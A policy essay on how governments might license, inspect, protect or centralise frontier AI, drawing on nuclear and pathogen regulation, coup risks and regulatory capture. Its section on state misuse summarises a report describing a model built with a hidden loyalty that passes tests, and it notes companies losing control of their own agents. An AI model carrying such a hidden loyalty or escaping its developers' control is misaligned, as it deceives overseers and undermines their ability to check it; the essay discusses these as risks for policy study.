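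Jayapal's comparison supports licensing, but it is a poor argument for having Congress grant the licences. American states once chartered banks one at a time, and the bribery and favouritism this produced helped persuade New York to adopt a general banking law in 1838. Her charters would also last ten years, though a leading laboratory releases a new frontier model about every seven weeks. Many of her conditions, such as a union seat on the board, have little to do with security.

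*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. Government scientists and security agencies would publish both within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to buildings and models, and test whether the safeguards could prevent theft and misuse. The Pentagon already stations staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

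ARI uses a fictional company, Unicorn AI, to describe in more detail how such examiners might work. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works there permanently. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it deploys a new model, even internally. A separate team from a national laboratory then has 30 days to test a version without safeguards. If the team finds nothing, Unicorn can proceed. If it finds a danger that Unicorn missed, the company has seven days to answer with a plan and can't deploy the model in the meantime. Unicorn also reports every quarter how much of its research AI does, and the examiners file their own estimate, so a large difference would reveal a false report.

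This plan applies to internal use, which most current rules cover weakly or not at all. If each examiner cost $500,000 a year, a team of 12 would cost $6 million, which Anthropic earned in less than an hour in the third quarter of 2026. The delay would cost a company far more, even if it developed its next model while it waited. ARI wants one evaluation before internal use and another before release. If each took 30 days, the two together would take longer than the usual seven weeks between releases.

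ARI would not license training, so a thief could still steal a finished model before its first evaluation, but the resident examiners could inspect how the company stored it. The evaluators would work in a government-controlled environment, and if the company had to put a copy of the weights there, thieves could target that copy too.

Congress hasn't decided who could order a company to suspend or shut down a model. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two other bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent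 catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order shutdowns after certain catastrophic incidents. The commerce secretary's power would be more useful, because he could act before the harm and the power would cover models that a company never meant to sell.

### Nuclear power, from state monopoly to licences

The United States has tried both state ownership and licensing with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it, and put five civilian commissioners in charge. Information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. But the government still depended on the expertise of private companies, which did much of the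 work. General Electric and Union Carbide, for example, ran government plants as contractors.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence, because it wanted a civilian industry. The government still owned the fuel for another ten years. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics complained that it usually put promotion first. In 1974 Congress gave safety regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the industry.

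Each American nuclear power plant has at least two resident NRC inspectors, who can go anywhere on the site without notice. Specialists visit to examine particular systems. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock attack to test the guards.

The NRC also defines the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, much as RAND did for AI companies. Under NRC rules, a plant's operator doesn't have to defend it against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, because that is the state's job. If the same rule applied to AI, a company would have to reach about SL3 itself, and the government would be responsible for security beyond that level.

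Licensing has had serious failures. In 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company money. The resident inspectors had also missed the corrosion.

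Inspectors have also failed to account for material. By 1965 a licensed fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, was missing more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Investigators never established whether someone had stolen it or the plant had lost it in processing.

An AI inspector would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. A reactor stays in one place and changes little for decades, so the NRC could take nearly four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Engineers can also calculate roughly what a reactor will do before they build it, while developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it. Lawmakers could borrow resident inspectors, mock attacks and a definition of the attackers a site must withstand from nuclear law, but not its slow design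 approvals.

### Dangerous pathogens

The rules for dangerous pathogens are in some ways a better model, since pathogens can copy themselves. Anyone who takes a few drops from a vial can grow more, and the vial looks the same as before.

Two government departments, Health and Agriculture, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress created its present form in 2002, after anthrax spores sent by post killed five people. The programme covers roughly 60 germs and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, at a little over 200 organisations. A laboratory must register before it possesses any of them. The FBI checks everyone with access and repeats the check at least every three years. Laboratories need prior approval to send a sample to another laboratory, and separate permission for some experiments, such as making a germ resistant to drugs. Laboratories that hold the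 most dangerous agents must also watch their staff for signs that someone has become a risk.

Inspectors visit a laboratory before it registers and before each renewal, which is due at least every three years. They can also arrive unannounced. They look at stocks, entry records, training and security plans, and may copy any record.

The reporting rule for laboratories is much stricter than the American rules on AI. A laboratory must report the theft or loss of a sample immediately, even if it has already recovered the sample and nobody was hurt. California, New York and Illinois could apply the same requirement to model weights.

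The programme has failed most conspicuously at the government's own laboratories. An Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, posted live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over about 12 years because it wrongly believed it had killed the samples. Inspectors had relied on the laboratory's own tests, much as Anthropic relied on its evaluator's belief that the internet connection was closed. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access. He died before he could be tried, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the FBI's conclusion. Ivins kept his access for years under the new rules, so if the FBI was right, the background checks repeatedly cleared the man who had sent the letters.

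Strict rules also made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues found in 2010 that work on anthrax and Ebola continued after 2002, but each paper took about two to five times as much research funding as before. An AI company would probably fight a rule that raised costs this much across its whole research staff. It could bear the cost more easily if the rule applied only to the few people who can access the model weights.

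A scientist has to be in the laboratory to work with Ebola, so the FBI needs to vet only several thousand people nationwide. People can use AI remotely, so far more can have access. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's contractor platforms alone, and hundreds of millions could use Fable 5. The programme also works from a list of germs, which officials review every two years. A list of dangerous models would be out of date within months, so an AI regulator would have to control models based on their abilities, which are much harder to measure than a germ is to identify.

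### Joint protection

Neither model covers how a company should keep out a foreign intelligence service. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and was later a deputy national security adviser, said in December that the AI laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Brianna Rosen argued that they would also need more help from the government, including classified threat assessments and specialised security staff. Gupta relays both remarks from the Financial Times in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

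Their case rests on knowledge that only the state has. For example, an agency might learn from an intercepted message that foreign spies have compromised a company that supplies cooling equipment to data centres. An AI company studying its own network couldn't detect this until the spies used the equipment against it. If the agency can warn a few employees with security clearances, the company can remove the equipment before that happens. The NSA has offered similar help to defence contractors since 2020 through a dedicated centre.

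In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre as a permanent body for such exchanges, and calls for "more bridges — not higher walls" between the government and the companies. She thinks officials and Anthropic had to invent the rules during the June dispute because they had no shared set of facts. She also worries about biology, where the evidence of what hostile states are trying to do is highly classified.

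Arnold would go further for the most dangerous models, with government-audited data centres, security clearances, continuous security training and insider-threat awareness programmes. He would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary, and describes the spending as a joint investment by the government and the companies.

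The companies have asked for cooperation too. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in August the two companies joined more than 100 organisations in an open letter on AI-enabled hacking, asking governments to coordinate communication with industry. OpenAI's June plan also lists classified intelligence among the things no private company can replicate. The companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they lack an intelligence agency's access to information.

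This position is the best of the four on expertise but much weaker on incentives, because a company that expects the state to protect it may spend less of its own money on security. Neuberger's word "required" therefore matters. Help from the NSA should come with a minimum standard, or taxpayers will pay for security that the company should have bought anyway.

Public accountability would be even worse, because most of the cooperation would be secret and the agencies have their own uses for unpatched flaws and weak encryption. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had been collecting the communications of foreign targets from nine American internet companies through secret legal orders. An AI company holds an enormous number of private conversations. The specialists who help it guard its weights don't need to read those conversations, and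 a law could bar them from doing so.

Joint protection settles how to guard a model but largely leaves open who approves a release or orders a halt, so a government could combine it with either company discretion or licences.

### A single state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could handle AI far more capable than people. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building it by about 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might become something like defence contractors, with their core researchers moving to a secure site, rather than simply being seized.

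He gave three main reasons. Only the state could protect the weights from China. The technology's power would be comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and it should be under an elected government's chain of command instead of a CEO's. A secure lead over China would also give the project time to slow down when a model seemed dangerous, which companies in a close race can't easily do.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds that governments played a much larger part in earlier technologies of this importance, including nuclear weapons and space travel. Events in 2026 partly support Aschenbrenner. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could keep out a determined state, and each lost control of its own agents.

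Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, asked in a 2024 essay whether there should be just one Western AI project. They thought the effect on racing was unclear, because a merger would end the competition among American companies, but China might respond to a state project as it would to a weapons programme. They were also unsure about the effect on security, because a single project would have fewer places to attack but would draw more spies. It seemed clear to them that whoever led the only project would have far more power than the head of one company among several. They tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake.

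Their view seems right for present models. A government can supply intelligence and guards to several companies without merging them. A merger would also do nothing about GLM-5.3 or other open models from abroad, and a state project would not guarantee protection against spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with full access to the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

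A project could become more attractive if models grew so dangerous that even SL4 security was too weak and no company would pay for SL5. A state can provide vetted staff and guarded buildings more easily than a company can. But the state would then control every decision in the table, and no other body could refuse.

### How a state could misuse its control

A government that can inspect, delay or take over a model can also use it. Semafor suggests that the practical purpose of the 30-day review is to give the US government a head start, which could be valuable for offensive cyber operations as well as for defence. A month of early access to a powerful model helps regulators examine it carefully, but it is also useful for espionage.

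In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden considered the much worse danger that AI could help someone seize a country illegally. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

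The report describes three ways this could happen:

- a head of state or of a company orders that the AI systems in an army or a bureaucracy obey one person, openly replacing staff who might object
- someone builds a hidden loyalty into a model, which passes its tests and later spreads through the government, because officials don't know it is there
- a small group keeps the best model to itself and uses it to plan, hack and design weapons better than everyone who might stop it

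The third was the closest to reality in 2026. Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview for some weeks before any comparable model was public. Nothing suggests that they used it to gain power, and a model that can break into weakly defended networks is far less capable than one that can run an army. But the same weeks of exclusive access would have been dangerous if an intelligence agency with political orders had had them, and the public would probably not have known.

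The report also counts the leaders of AI companies among the most likely culprits, so state control is only one route to this outcome. Most of its remedies are meant to prevent any one person from having sole control. It recommends that several bodies have access to the most advanced AI capabilities, that outside auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that models refuse to help anyone break the law to gain power. It also recommends that governments avoid buying all their military AI from one supplier.

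By this standard, a single state project is the most dangerous position, because it puts the model, the army and the inspectors under one president. Leaving all decisions to the company is also poor, since an executive could order uses that no outsider would see. Licensing is the safest of the four on this point, provided the regulator can stop a company from using a model but can't order it to use the model for the government.

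A company's ability to refuse a government is also a safeguard. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. That dispute suggests how a government might treat a licensed company that refused an improper request. A licence law should therefore list the grounds on which an official can suspend a model, require written reasons, and let a court review them within days. The June order against Fable 5 had none of these protections.

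### Regulatory capture

A regulator can also come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. This happens easily without bribery, because the regulator depends on the industry for information and often for staff, and each company cares far more about a decision than any member of the public does. For example, the NRC had the power to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant but delayed, partly to save the owner money.

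AI regulators would be especially exposed to capture, because only a few companies understand frontier models and they can pay experts much more than the government can. CAISI already depends on the companies for access, and it would need their help to develop its tests. ARI (2026) proposes that government employees conduct the examinations at first, with private verifiers added only when there is a market "that can resist capture". That seems wise, since private evaluators who hope for repeat business have even more reason to be lenient.

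A recent case in the chip industry makes the risk less theoretical. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions, though nobody has shown that they did. Under the FRONTIER Act, his office would decide whether to halt a frontier model, and many people would doubt the decision whichever way it went.

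The government can also put political pressure on a company. Lau and colleagues also report that in November, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after he had resigned, and that the board did so. A president willing to do this might also intervene when a regulator decides which model to delay.

Nuclear regulation offers some partial remedies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Fees on the industry protect the NRC's budget from Congress, but they also give the industry a reason to complain about every extra inspector. In 1974 Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The same principle would keep decisions about AI releases away from officials who buy AI for the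 armed forces or sell American technology abroad. An independent commission would be better than a cabinet secretary, but its independence has limits. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

### International control

A national regulator can't inspect a laboratory in another country, so some people hope for international control. The United States proposed this for nuclear energy in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of the work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running.

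The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has the more modest task of checking that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Iraq still ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and the world learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. AI inspectors would have no material to weigh, though they could count chips and visit large data centres. But a country could run a stolen model on a small part of the computing power needed to train it.

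OpenAI suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could develop shared tests and, over time, ways to check that governments keep their agreements. That would be slow, so governments could start with a simpler agreement that needs no inspectors. Each country would require its companies to warn a foreign government within a day or two of learning that their models have entered that government's systems. Australia waited 84 days to hear about the intrusion into its Medicare portal.
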